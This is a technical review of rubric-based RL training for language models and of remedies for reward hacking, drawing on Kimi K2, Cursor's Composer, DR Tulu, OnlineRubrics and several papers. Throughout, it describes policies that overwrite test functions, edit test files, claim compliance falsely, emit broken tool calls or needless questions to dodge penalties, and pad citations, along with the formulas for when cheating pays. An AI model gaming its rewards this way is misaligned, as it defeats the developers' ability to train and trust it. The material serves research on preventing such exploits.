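The first policy's answer only described a derivation and scored 1.000. The second policy's answer to the same prompt supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648. A penalty item for false claims, applied as a deduction, would have to subtract more than 35% of the total positive weight to reverse that order. Under RIFL's all-or-nothing rule, both answers would get 0. Requiring evidence addresses the problem directly because it removes the points awarded for the claim and keeps the credit for the formulas.

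The difference is greatest in the tied groups, where all eight answers received full rubric credit. If all eight contained a false claim, a new criterion would leave them tied, but a judge that looks for evidence could separate them by how much of the requested content each includes.

A criterion discourages false claims even in otherwise sound answers. It also adds little to the judge's output, since two more yes-or-no verdicts take far less text than a quotation for every criterion, which matters when a judge has to grade thousands of answers during training. The two remedies can be used together, but neither paper trained policies to compare them.

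### Training against a judge that runs programs

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing an evidence-based judge as a training reward. Its system, ReVeR, writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The judge can run short programs to check properties such as word counts, and it is instructed to treat a mandatory requirement as unmet if there isn't enough evidence for it.

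They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions of ReVeR and with two older systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, whose judges compare pairs of answers by reading them. IFEval and MulDimIF, the two test sets in the table, measure whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Reward used in training | Explicit claims of compliance in 541 IFEval answers | Compliance statements in 1,200 MulDimIF answers | Capitalisation instructions failed in MulDimIF |
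|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| Rubric-RM | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| Rubric-ARM | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained by imitation | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| ReVeR, rubric writer also trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 25 | 4% |

Training with Rubric-ARM raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 52.9 to 62.0, though most of the gain vanished once the evaluation controlled for style. But the policy followed instructions less well, meeting every instruction on 63.4% of IFEval prompts, down from 72.1%. IFEval's looser measure also accepts an answer if it passes without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic formatting. On that measure the policy scored 75.4%, slightly above the starting model's 74.5%, so much of the failure came from the text it had added around its answers. A closing remark that claims compliance can itself break an instruction, such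 as one to write the whole reply in lower case.

Both ReVeR policies almost never made such claims, which fits Liu and Wang's explanation that a claim can't change the count a program returns. But the policy trained with Rubric-RM made only one explicit claim on IFEval, even though its judge had no programs either. The systems also differ in their rubrics and how they compare answers, and each policy comes from a single training run, so the programs may not be the main reason for the difference.

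Programs can also pass answers that a reader would reject. Viswanathan and colleagues scored some checklist items with both a program and a judge. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one answer mixed fragments of Spanish with English, Chinese and stray symbols. The program gave it 100 out of 100, and the judge gave it 0.

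## Side effects of penalties: Kimi K2, Cursor's Composer and a coding experiment

A penalty discourages one behaviour but does not determine what the policy will write instead. If a rubric penalises padding, the policy may drop only the padding, as the developer wants. It may also drop useful detail that the judge would count as padding. Or it may stop fully answering the questions on which it usually loses points, for example by asking the user for more information. The share of padded answers falls in all three cases, so a developer who tracks only that number can't tell which has happened.

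### A penalty that worked

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties stopped most of the cheating and the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at its task. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy submits its solution as a file and can also edit the file that tests it. It had first learned to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it cheated in up to 96% of its test answers.

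In the penalised runs, an honest solution scored 1, a cheating one scored $1-p$ and a failure scored 0, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The share of puzzles that the policy really solved kept rising. The penalties also reduced cheating on programming problems outside the training set. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

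These penalties are mild, since even the largest leaves a cheating answer with more points than an honest failure. They can work anyway because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If a group contains $h$ honest solutions and $f$ honest failures, a cheating answer scores above the group's average only when

$$\frac{f}{h} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Cheating is advantageous when there is more than one failure for every three honest solutions if $p$ is 0.25, or more than three failures for every honest solution if $p$ is 0.75. A partial penalty therefore discourages cheating only if the policy can already solve many of its problems.

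Cheating was also easy to detect because every method involved changing a file. A simple comparison of the files before and after caught every case and never flagged an honest answer. A judge that looks for padding or flattery has no equivalent test.

The exploit rate alone is not enough to judge a remedy. In the same experiments, a strict prompt instruction against tampering also brought cheating below 20%, but the share of puzzles solved fell to zero.

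### Kimi K2 and the cost to honest doubt

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, wrote two rules for training Kimi K2 (July 2025) that target much the same habits as Ant Group's detector. One forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question. The other forbids any sentence or clause that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request, though the model may still describe what the answer contains.

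Moonshot used the rules for open-ended requests such as creative writing. K2 wrote several answers to each prompt, then judged them by comparing them in pairs and ranking them. It used three sets of criteria: general ones such as clarity and a natural conversational tone, the two rules against exploits, and criteria that people had written for specific kinds of request. Neither rule against exploits has a fixed deduction. Moonshot could make a criterion mandatory, but the judge had some freedom to weigh the criteria against its own preferences. A compliment could therefore decide the comparison when two answers were close in quality but make no difference when one was much better.

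Moonshot warns that these criteria may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It attributes this to the rules against exploits, which prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the general criteria, which reward a single, definite answer when the user asks for a choice.

The first of these reasons doesn't quite match the published rules. Neither rule mentions disclaimers, and "I might be wrong" doesn't explain why an answer is good. The judge may have had fuller instructions than the ones Moonshot published, or it may have extended a ban on favourable self-assessment to unfavourable remarks. In the second case, the penalty spread to a useful behaviour that the rule didn't mention. Ant Group's detector wouldn't flag a hedge if it followed its written steps.

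In a hypothetical case, a patient on warfarin asks about a herbal supplement that few studies have tested. One answer is, "I might be wrong, because there is little research on this combination, so ask your pharmacist first." Another is that the supplement is safe. A judge that penalises hedging could score the second answer higher, although the first is better advice. A narrower criterion would penalise only disclaimers that add no information, such as "This may not be accurate" at the end of every answer. It would not penalise the remark about the research, which gives the patient a reason to ask the pharmacist.

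Overconfidence is a plausible side effect of the rules, which Moonshot anticipated but did not measure. Measuring it would require training a version of K2 without the rules, then comparing how often each version hedges and how often it is right when it doesn't. Overconfidence would matter because K2 gets many facts wrong. It answered 31.0% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

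### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, saw its coding model, Composer, avoid penalties during training on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

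To illustrate the incentive, suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If Composer completes a task 80% of the time, a proper attempt averages 0.6 points, so breaking the call would lower its average score. If it completes a task 10% of the time, a proper attempt averages −0.8 points, so it would score higher on average by breaking the call.

A discarded example produces no update, so nothing directly reinforced the broken calls. Jackson and colleagues don't explain why these calls became more common, but the likely reason is that most proper attempts at hard tasks failed, so the updates made such attempts less probable. Other outputs had to become more probable in turn, and broken calls were among the few that no update pushed down.

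Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. With the invented numbers, a broken call would now lose 1 point, the same as a failure, while a proper attempt would have a chance of success.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so asking a question was safer than making an edit that might fail. Jackson and colleagues write that "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward function. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

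The fix for broken tool calls would not have worked here. A broken call is never useful, but a clarifying question is the right response to an ambiguous request, so penalising all questions would have encouraged Composer to guess. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward function until that rate stabilised, though it doesn't report what it changed. A developer who adds a penalty can likewise track how often the policy still performs the useful behaviour most similar to the penalised one.

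### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

Composer's broken calls are a reason not to discard bad examples. But when a detector wrongly flags a good answer, discarding does less harm than a penalty, because it only wastes the answer instead of training the policy away from it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and if the model defined a function with the same name, its version replaced the real one. An answer counted as an exploit if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

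In the team's first round of experiments, published in December 2025, Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests in 0.09% of its answers before training. After 200 training steps with no countermeasure, 79% of its answers were exploits. In another 14%, the model overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct.

Both countermeasures worked when the detector was perfect. The exploit rate was about zero with penalties and 0.9% with discarding, and in both cases the policy solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

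With imperfect detectors, there was a trade-off between discarding flagged answers and penalising them. Across the runs with different detectors, the exploit rate rose above 20% in four runs that used discarding and in only one that used penalties. But at equal detector accuracy, the policies trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems, probably because penalising a wrongly flagged answer also discourages the sound code in it. These differences are rough because each setting had only three runs.

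The 2026 experiments used ten runs per setting and doubled the training to 400 steps, and discarding exploits looked worse. Exploits came to outnumber correct answers in four of the ten runs, even though the labels were perfect and training never used an exploit. This happened because the detector rightly let through some answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. Those answers earned full marks, so the updates reinforced both the overwriting and the solution. Once a policy routinely overwrites the tests, it produces an exploit whenever its solution is wrong.

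This suggests that the criterion should target the habit of overwriting tests, not just the harmful result. A detector that flagged every overwritten test would have caught the behaviour while the solutions were still correct, but it would also reject some working solutions.

Discarding can also fail when the detector flags too many answers. In one of the 2025 runs, discarding removed more than half of the policy's answers. The few exploits the detector missed then made up most of the remaining answers, and the exploit spread quickly.

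### How large a penalty has to be

In this experiment, code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. A successful exploit therefore earned 3.5 points, more than the standard penalty of 3.

Suppose the detector is right with probability $a$, and its errors are random and equally common for exploits and honest answers. Let $P$ be the penalty and $s$ the probability that an honest attempt solves the problem. The average rewards are:

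$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - aP \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - (1-a)P$$

The last term accounts for false alarms. With a 90% accurate detector and the standard penalty, an exploit earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 1.25. Wong and colleagues give these figures for their own runs, where the solve rate was roughly 35% when exploits tended to spread.

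Setting the two rewards equal gives the smallest penalty that stops the exploit from paying:

$$P = \frac{3(1-s)}{2a-1}$$

| Detector accuracy | Problem the policy never solves | Problem it solves 20% of the time | Problem it solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 3.75 |
| 50% | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough |

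Before training, the policy solved about 20% of the problems in the standard training set. With a 90% accurate detector, the standard penalty was therefore only just large enough for an average problem and too small for harder ones. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the penalty has to be large enough for each problem, not just the average one. On a problem that the policy never solves, the exploit still scores higher, at 0.8 against 0.2.

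The formula also suggests that easier problems should help, and they did. When Wong and colleagues used a training set on which the policy started at 49%, exploits took over in 60% of the runs without a penalty, compared with 100% on the standard set. Honest solutions raise the average score that an exploit has to beat, much as in the number puzzles.

Real detectors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy, partly because penalised behaviour can become harder to detect during training. The team tried an LLM judge and a probe, a small classifier run on the policy's internal activations. With the standard penalty, exploits still took over in most runs with either detector. Compared with before training, the policies trained with the judge were only slightly better at programming, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

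### False alarms and answers that attempt nothing

Halving the standard penalty left it too weak to curb the exploit at all, and larger penalties suppressed it better. But with a larger penalty, each false alarm also lowers the reward more, and some policies responded by no longer trying to solve the problems.

This happened most often with a penalty that grew in proportion to the detector's suspicion, up to 6 points, which was twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of the runs with this penalty, the policy collapsed. It solved fewer than half as many problems as before training and hardly used the exploit. Some policies wrote a function that returned its input, and others left the answer blank or filled it with meaningless text.

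This happens because of how answers are scored. Suppose the detector gives an honest but incorrect solution a suspicion of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solution earns 0.5 points for compiling and loses 1.8, for a total of −1.3. A one-line program that does nothing also compiles, and if its suspicion is 0, it keeps the full 0.5. On a problem that the policy can't solve, the empty program is the highest-scoring honest answer available, so the training update makes such programs more likely. In the run that Wong and colleagues show in detail, nearly all the flagged answers were false alarms by the time the policy stopped trying to solve the problems.

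The collapse resembles Composer's broken tool calls, although it came from penalising rather than discarding. In both cases, an honest attempt at a hard task had a lower expected reward than no real attempt, so the policy learned not to really try.

Collapses occurred in only 12 of the study's 670 training runs, and two of those had a different cause, partial credit for passing some of the tests. Still, the collapsed runs would have looked like successes if judged by exploit rate alone. A developer also needs to track the share of problems solved or, where no program can check the answers, read some of the highest-scoring answers after the penalty takes effect.

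Discarding works better when there are false alarms. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on patients' questions, adding a suggested diagnosis to each, half of them wrong. An answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient's mistake, and the policy learned to agree with the patient too often.

A probe with a strict threshold, used as a penalty, did not reduce this. On test examples, it caught only 18% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 10% of the other answers. The team then lowered the threshold, discarded the flagged answers instead of penalising them, and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. At the new threshold, the probe caught 75% of the exploits but wrongly flagged 48% of the other answers. Even so, the exploit rate was 22.4 percentage points lower than with no detector, matching the level of a policy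 trained without the loophole. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 1.2 points.

The result doesn't rule out penalties for such cases. With a more capable LLM judge, a lower threshold and easier questions, penalties reduced the exploit rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. False alarms do the most damage when they are frequent and heavily penalized, so a developer who lowers a detector's threshold to catch more exploits should be wary of also raising the penalty.

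### Correcting the mistake where it occurs

Penalising and discarding both apply to the whole answer, even if only one sentence in it is at fault. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that a single rollout from a coding model can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one failed tool call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward. A penalty large enough to discourage that call would also discourage all the useful work in the same rollout.

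For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a form of training that acts only on the message containing a mistake. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system goes back to that point and inserts a hint into the context, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. An update then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

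Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool calls. In principle, it would also suit the habits that Moonshot's rules target. For example, a hint to leave out the opening compliment would change the first sentence of an answer and have little effect on an honest hedge later in it.

The announcement doesn't compare the method with an ordinary penalty, so any advantage is inferred from its design. The method also needs something to find the mistake and write a suitable hint, which is harder for a misplaced compliment than for a tool call that returns an error. A false alarm would still train the model in the wrong direction, but the damage would begin with one message instead of the whole rollout.

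## Rubrics rewritten during training: DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics

At Ant Group and Meta, people noticed an exploit in the policy's answers and wrote a criterion against it, but the criterion stayed the same while the policy kept changing. DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics, published in late 2025, use a language model for both steps, which reads new answers throughout training and adds criteria to the rubric. Whether the rubric keeps up with the policy depends on which answers that model sees and what happens to its criteria afterwards.

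### One training step in DR Tulu

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open model for deep research, which means answering a question by searching the web and scientific papers and then writing a long report with citations. They started with Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples from stronger systems, and then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 prompts.

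Each prompt has two sets of criteria. For most prompts, a language model writes the persistent set from search results before training, and this set never changes. The active set starts empty. Whenever the prompt comes up in training, the system goes through five steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers and runs its own searches for each.
2. A rubric writer, GPT-4.1, receives the question, the eight answers with the text their searches returned, and the current criteria. It proposes up to five new items. Positive items reward strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative items penalise faults.
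3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, old and new. It reads only the final answer, not the searches.
4. The scores update the policy through GRPO.
5. The system drops any active item on which all eight answers got the same verdict. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their verdicts and stores the top five for the prompt's next appearance.

The rubric score follows the same formula as in *RAR^2*, with negative weights for the penalty items.

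The rubric writer's instructions restrict the use of penalties. A negative item should describe an active mistake, not the lack of something good, and must not simply mirror a positive item. The prompt's sample negative item, "Causal Misattribution", reads "Conflates correlation with causation when interpreting data or making recommendations". This is a reasoning error that would not obviously earn a policy points. The prompt doesn't mention reward hacking. The writer also isn't shown any scores, so it can't pick out answers that scored too high and has to recognise an exploit as a flaw from the text alone.

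### How copied text earns a citation reward

Shao and colleagues give two examples of exploits that negative items could catch. Both target a separate citation reward, which splits an answer into claims and checks whether the cited text is relevant to each claim and supports it. The policy can satisfy this check by copying search results word for word, because the source always supports text copied from it. It can also write a long passage to satisfy the rubric and then append irrelevant statements with citations.

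The second trick raises the reward because the published formula doesn't check whether a claim helps to answer the question. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average citation score of the claims, plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a real search result. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Six have good citations and score 1. The other four need citations but lack them, so they score 0. If all the answer's citations point to real results, the reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. If the policy then appends ten sentences copied from its search results, each with a correct citation, sixteen of the twenty claims score 1 and the reward rises to 0.88.

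A single negative item could easily cancel this gain, because citations have only a small weight in the total reward. If that weight were 0.2, the copied sentences would add 0.024. In a rubric with eight equally weighted positive items, a penalty item of the same weight would subtract 0.125. But the penalty only works if the rubric writer proposes it at the right time.

### Which penalties the system keeps

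If a share $p$ of the eight answers shows an exploit, the standard deviation of the penalty item's verdicts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table assumes the judge gives only verdicts of 0 or 1 and all items have equal weight.

| Answers that show the exploit | Standard deviation | What happens to the penalty item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | Dropped |
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | Kept only if it ranks in the top five |
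| 2 of 8 | 0.43 | Kept only if it ranks in the top five |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Has the highest possible value |
| 6 of 8 | 0.43 | Kept only if it ranks in the top five |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | Kept only if it ranks in the top five |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | Dropped |

Dropping an item with zero variance doesn't change the current update, because GRPO cancels a shift that all eight scores share, so any harm comes later. The effects described next are inferred from the published procedure, since Shao and colleagues don't follow individual penalty items through a training run.

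If all eight answers in a group copy their sources, the system drops the penalty for copying. The rubric writer may not even propose the penalty, because its instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to every answer. Once one answer avoids copying, the writer can see a difference between the answers, and a new penalty would favour that answer immediately. But if the policy copies in 95% of its answers, all eight answers in a group will contain copied text about two thirds of the time.

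The same problem arises when an exploit has become rare. If the policy copies in only 5% of its answers, about two thirds of the groups of eight answers contain no copying, and in each of those the system drops the penalty that may have suppressed it. The exploit can then return. The writer can propose the penalty again, and the new item applies to the same eight answers that prompted it, but this protection depends on the writer noticing the same fault repeatedly.

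The ranking can also drop a penalty for an exploit before the exploit spreads, when the penalty would be most useful. A penalty that applies to one answer in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33. Five positive items that each split the answers six to two would push it out, because they have higher standard deviations and the ranking doesn't account for how serious a fault is.

Stored items are also used rarely, because each applies only to the prompt it was written for. The longest run took 4,000 steps with 32 prompts in each and went through the training prompts 14.5 times, so a given prompt came up about once every 276 steps. A penalty stored at step 1,000 would next apply around step 1,276, to answers from a policy that had changed considerably. To penalise copying across the whole training set, the writer has to spot it separately on each prompt, so most of the protection must come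 from newly written items.

*ARBOR* (2026) makes the related criticism that most rubric-based training methods write criteria for each prompt separately, which may cause conflicts between prompts. Its system for search agents merges these draft criteria into a shared store and continually removes outdated ones. A shared store would let a penalty discovered on one prompt apply to later prompts.

### What DR Tulu's experiments tested

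The first version of the paper compared evolving rubrics with the persistent search-based criteria alone. After 650 steps, the policy trained with evolving rubrics averaged 58.2 over four benchmarks, against 57.3 without them. It did better on three and slightly worse on HealthBench. The later version, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* (ICML 2026), reports a gain of up to 2 points that widens with training. In another test, Qwen3-8B replaced the two GPT models as judge and rubric writer, and the resulting policy scored within 1.3 points of the one trained with them. The policy started from the same small model, so the method doesn't seem to need a much stronger rubric writer, at least for benchmark scores.

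None of these comparisons separates the effect of the negative items from that of the positive ones. The positive items can add facts that the policy found in its searches. Shao and colleagues found that 52% of the evolving criteria contained a specific claim about what the answer should include, compared with 22% of criteria that a model wrote without searching. Better facts could account for most or all of the gain.

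In their survey, Chen and colleagues write that the negative items close loopholes as the policy discovers them. In the most directly relevant experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single prompt. It asked for a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The starting rubric's only criterion was to mention the first paper that proposed the technique. Some of the answers contained Python code, and in the published example the program loads a file of survey responses and measures how similar they are, as though the user had asked for an opinion poll. With evolving rubrics, negative items penalised the irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained it than in a run with the fixed criterion.

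So an automatically written penalty can work, but the conditions were favourable. With only one prompt, any stored item applied at every step rather than once every 276 steps. Only some of the answers contained code, so the rubric writer could compare answers with and without it. The two runs also differed in their positive items. And the code was a known quirk of Qwen models, not a way to satisfy the rubric's one criterion, so it was hardly an exploit.

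The main run offers little evidence on the citation exploits either. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps, because it had stopped improving and slowed training badly. In a comparison between steps 650 and 1,300, the policy averaged 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it. But switching it off also removed the incentive to copy sources. Citations later got worse, even though the evolving rubrics applied throughout, and the team switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. The citation exploits could therefore earn reward in only about a third of the run.

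Another result suggests that rewriting the rubric doesn't always keep the score reliable. A policy that skipped the imitation stage earned a higher training reward than one that went through it, but did far worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues list as possible causes that the policy hacked the training judge, that the benchmarks use different rubrics, and that a judge faced with eight poor answers may choose between them on superficial features. Among runs that began from the same model, training reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

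### OnlineRubrics: comparing the policy with a control

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, presents OnlineRubrics, a method that starts from rubrics written by people. These rubrics have about 10 criteria for each of 1,500 general prompts and about 18 for each of 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

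For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a control, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. For every pair, o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Another call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the policy's answers against the human-written and new criteria together.

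In the paper's example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the solid it forms dissolves slightly in acid. Rezaei and colleagues treat the first addition as a merit that the rubric misses and the second as needless detail. But the first addition is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Under its instructions, o3-mini must base every criterion on one of the answers and not add criteria from its own knowledge. A confident error could therefore become a criterion that rewards the same error in other answers. DR Tulu's rubric writer can at least check claims against search results.

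The instructions define reward hacking, tell o3-mini to look for it, and warn about answers that switch language in a way that might confuse the grader. But they allow only positive weights, so an exploit leads to a criterion that rewards its absence rather than a penalty item, though answers rank the same either way.

### The formal argument for adding criteria

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a short proof. It assumes that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric:

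$$U = w_E \cdot f_E + w_I \cdot f_I \qquad\qquad R = w_E \cdot f_E$$

Here $U$ is the true reward and $R$ is the rubric's score. The verdicts $f$ are 0 or 1 and the weights are $w$, with $E$ for the criteria in the rubric and $I$ for the missing ones. The score is wrong by $w_I \cdot f_I$, which can't exceed the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. The same limit carries over to the policy's update:

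$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The left side is the distance between the update the true reward would give and the one the rubric gives. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total missing weight. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10 and training adds some with a combined weight of 4, the limit falls by 40%.

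Lowering the limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the warfarin rubric lacks two criteria, one that adds 3 points for discussing this patient's risk factors and one that takes off 3 points for padding. Suppose also that every answer from the policy either discusses the risk factors and is padded, or does neither. The omissions then cancel, and the rubric's scores are correct. Adding only the criterion on risk factors halves the limit, but every padded answer now scores 3 points too many. A method that is better at finding missing positive criteria than missing penalties could therefore make the scores less accurate.

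The proof also assumes that the grader's verdicts are right and that new criteria come from the true set with the right weights. It therefore applies to what the rubric leaves out, not to exploits that mislead the grader, such as false claims of compliance.

### The choice of control

The control determines which exploits the comparison can reveal. If the policy has learned to praise itself in every answer, the difference appears in all eight pairs when the control is the model before training, which didn't do this. The policy from the previous step is only one update older and also praises itself, so using it as the control shows no difference. The model before training is a better control for an exploit that now appears in every answer, although it can't reveal faults that were there from the start.

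Even after OnlineRubrics detects the exploit, the new criterion has no effect until one of the policy's own 16 answers leaves out the self-praise, because GRPO does not score the control's answers, which serve only for comparison. OnlineRubrics will probably have the criterion in place by then, since at least seven of the eight pairs will still show the contrast with the original model. DR Tulu's rubric writer, by contrast, would have to detect one exception among eight answers.

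OnlineRubrics has to repeat this contrast because its published procedure starts every step with an empty list of new criteria. Each criterion applies only to the batch of answers for which o3-mini wrote it. A ranking therefore can't remove the penalty for a rare exploit, but if a suppressed exploit returns, it has to be discovered again.

### Benchmark gains

The table compares policies trained on the human-written rubrics alone with policies trained on those rubrics plus one of four kinds of addition. The first four result columns come from training on general prompts, and the last two come from training on expert prompts. The win rates on general and expert prompts compare each policy with the model before training. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

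| Criteria used in training | General prompts, win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert prompts, win rate | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Plus a universal requirement | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
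| Plus comparison with the model before training | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Plus comparison with the previous step | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Comparing pairs of answers gave better results than reading single answers in all but one case. Using the model from the previous step as the control did slightly better than using the model from before training on four of the six measures, even though it is worse for spotting an exploit that has spread. This suggests that most of the gain comes from covering more of what makes an answer good rather than from catching exploits.

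Longer answers probably also explain part of the gain. With the previous step as control, the AlpacaEval win rate was 8.6 points higher than with the human-written rubrics, but only 2.4 points higher after adjusting for length.

The second row shows the effect of the universal requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist but did not measure separately. Adding it to the human-written rubrics lowered the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 2 points and raised the length-adjusted one by 2.3. A requirement that discourages excess content would be expected to have this effect, since shorter answers lose the advantage that AlpacaEval's judge gives to length. The changes are small and could be partly due to chance.

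### Criteria aimed at exploits

Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to sort the changes to their rubrics into themes. One of the larger themes, "Holistic Evaluation & Anti-Gaming", contained 7.69% of the samples. An example is "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which would count against an answer that lists everything in the hope of matching a criterion.

In one complete example, a user has the chemical glyoxal and wants an economical plan for making another compound from it, with the hazards identified. The human-written rubric has 14 positive items worth 51 points and six penalties. The largest penalty takes off 10 points for a geometrically impossible molecule.

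Comparison with the model before training added 13 criteria worth 43 points. Two, worth 3 points each, restrain the answer. One requires a single language throughout, and the other allows only the necessary steps and hazards. Eight others, worth 25 points together, reward more content, such as a purification strategy, procedures for monitoring the reaction and advice on scaling up. A policy would earn many more points by adding this material than by keeping the plan concise. Mahmoud and colleagues saw conciseness and relevance decline under rubrics that, like these criteria, mostly rewarded content.

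The additions also weakened the human-written penalties. Originally, an impossible molecule deducted 10 of the 51 available points, or about 20% of the score. With 94 points available, the same penalty is about 11%, and the answer can make up the loss from the 43 new points. Penalties in DR Tulu also weaken whenever the writer adds positive items, though the limit of five stored items restricts the effect. A developer who lets a model add criteria would need to raise the old penalties proportionally or turn the most serious ones into vetoes.

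### What each system can miss

The two systems act equally often, since both write new criteria every time a prompt comes up. They differ in most other respects.

| | DR Tulu | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| What the rubric writer sees | Eight answers from the current policy, with their search results | Eight separate pairs, each with one answer from the policy and one from the control |
| What the system stores | Up to five items for each prompt | Nothing |
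| How it discourages an exploit | Takes off points | Gives points for avoiding it |
| Extra work for each prompt | One call to the writer and up to 80 to the judge | Eight comparisons, one call to merge duplicates, and the control's answers |
| Exploits it is likely to miss | Those in all eight answers | Those that the control shares |

DR Tulu needs so many judge calls because its judge checks one criterion at a time. Five stored criteria and five new ones, applied to eight answers, require 80 checks. The grader in OnlineRubrics reads the whole rubric at once, so new criteria make each call longer but don't add calls. Neither paper separately reports the resources used to rewrite rubrics. DR Tulu's longest run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours, but the main bottleneck was rate limits on the outside services the policy used while writing answers.

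In both systems, the rubric writer isn't given the grader's verdicts, so it can't tell when an answer received credit for something it didn't contain. If the writer and the grader both accept a false claim of compliance, the writer won't add a criterion against it. The writer also handles only one prompt per call. If a policy attached the same stock paragraph to thousands of unrelated answers, the writer might find it acceptable in each one. OnlineRubrics could detect the paragraph as a difference from the original model, but not how common it had become.

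### Writers that see scores or keep records

Some systems from 2026 give the rubric writer more information. In *EvoRS*, for example, an AI agent reads the policy's answers together with a record of their rewards. In a writing task, the agent found that many answers contained word-count tags, placeholders or leftover template text, and that several of these answers still earned high rewards. It added a penalty for such leftovers and later adjusted that penalty. This automates the search for suspiciously high scores that Ant Group's team did by hand.

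The agent could also detect when scores failed to separate the answers, as in a role-play task where a group of clearly different continuations scored within about 0.01 of each other. It revised the criteria so that the policy had to put real content inside the required blocks and could no longer earn credit for the tags alone. Like the evidence requirement in *OPD Before RL*, this change removes the undeserved points instead of offsetting them.

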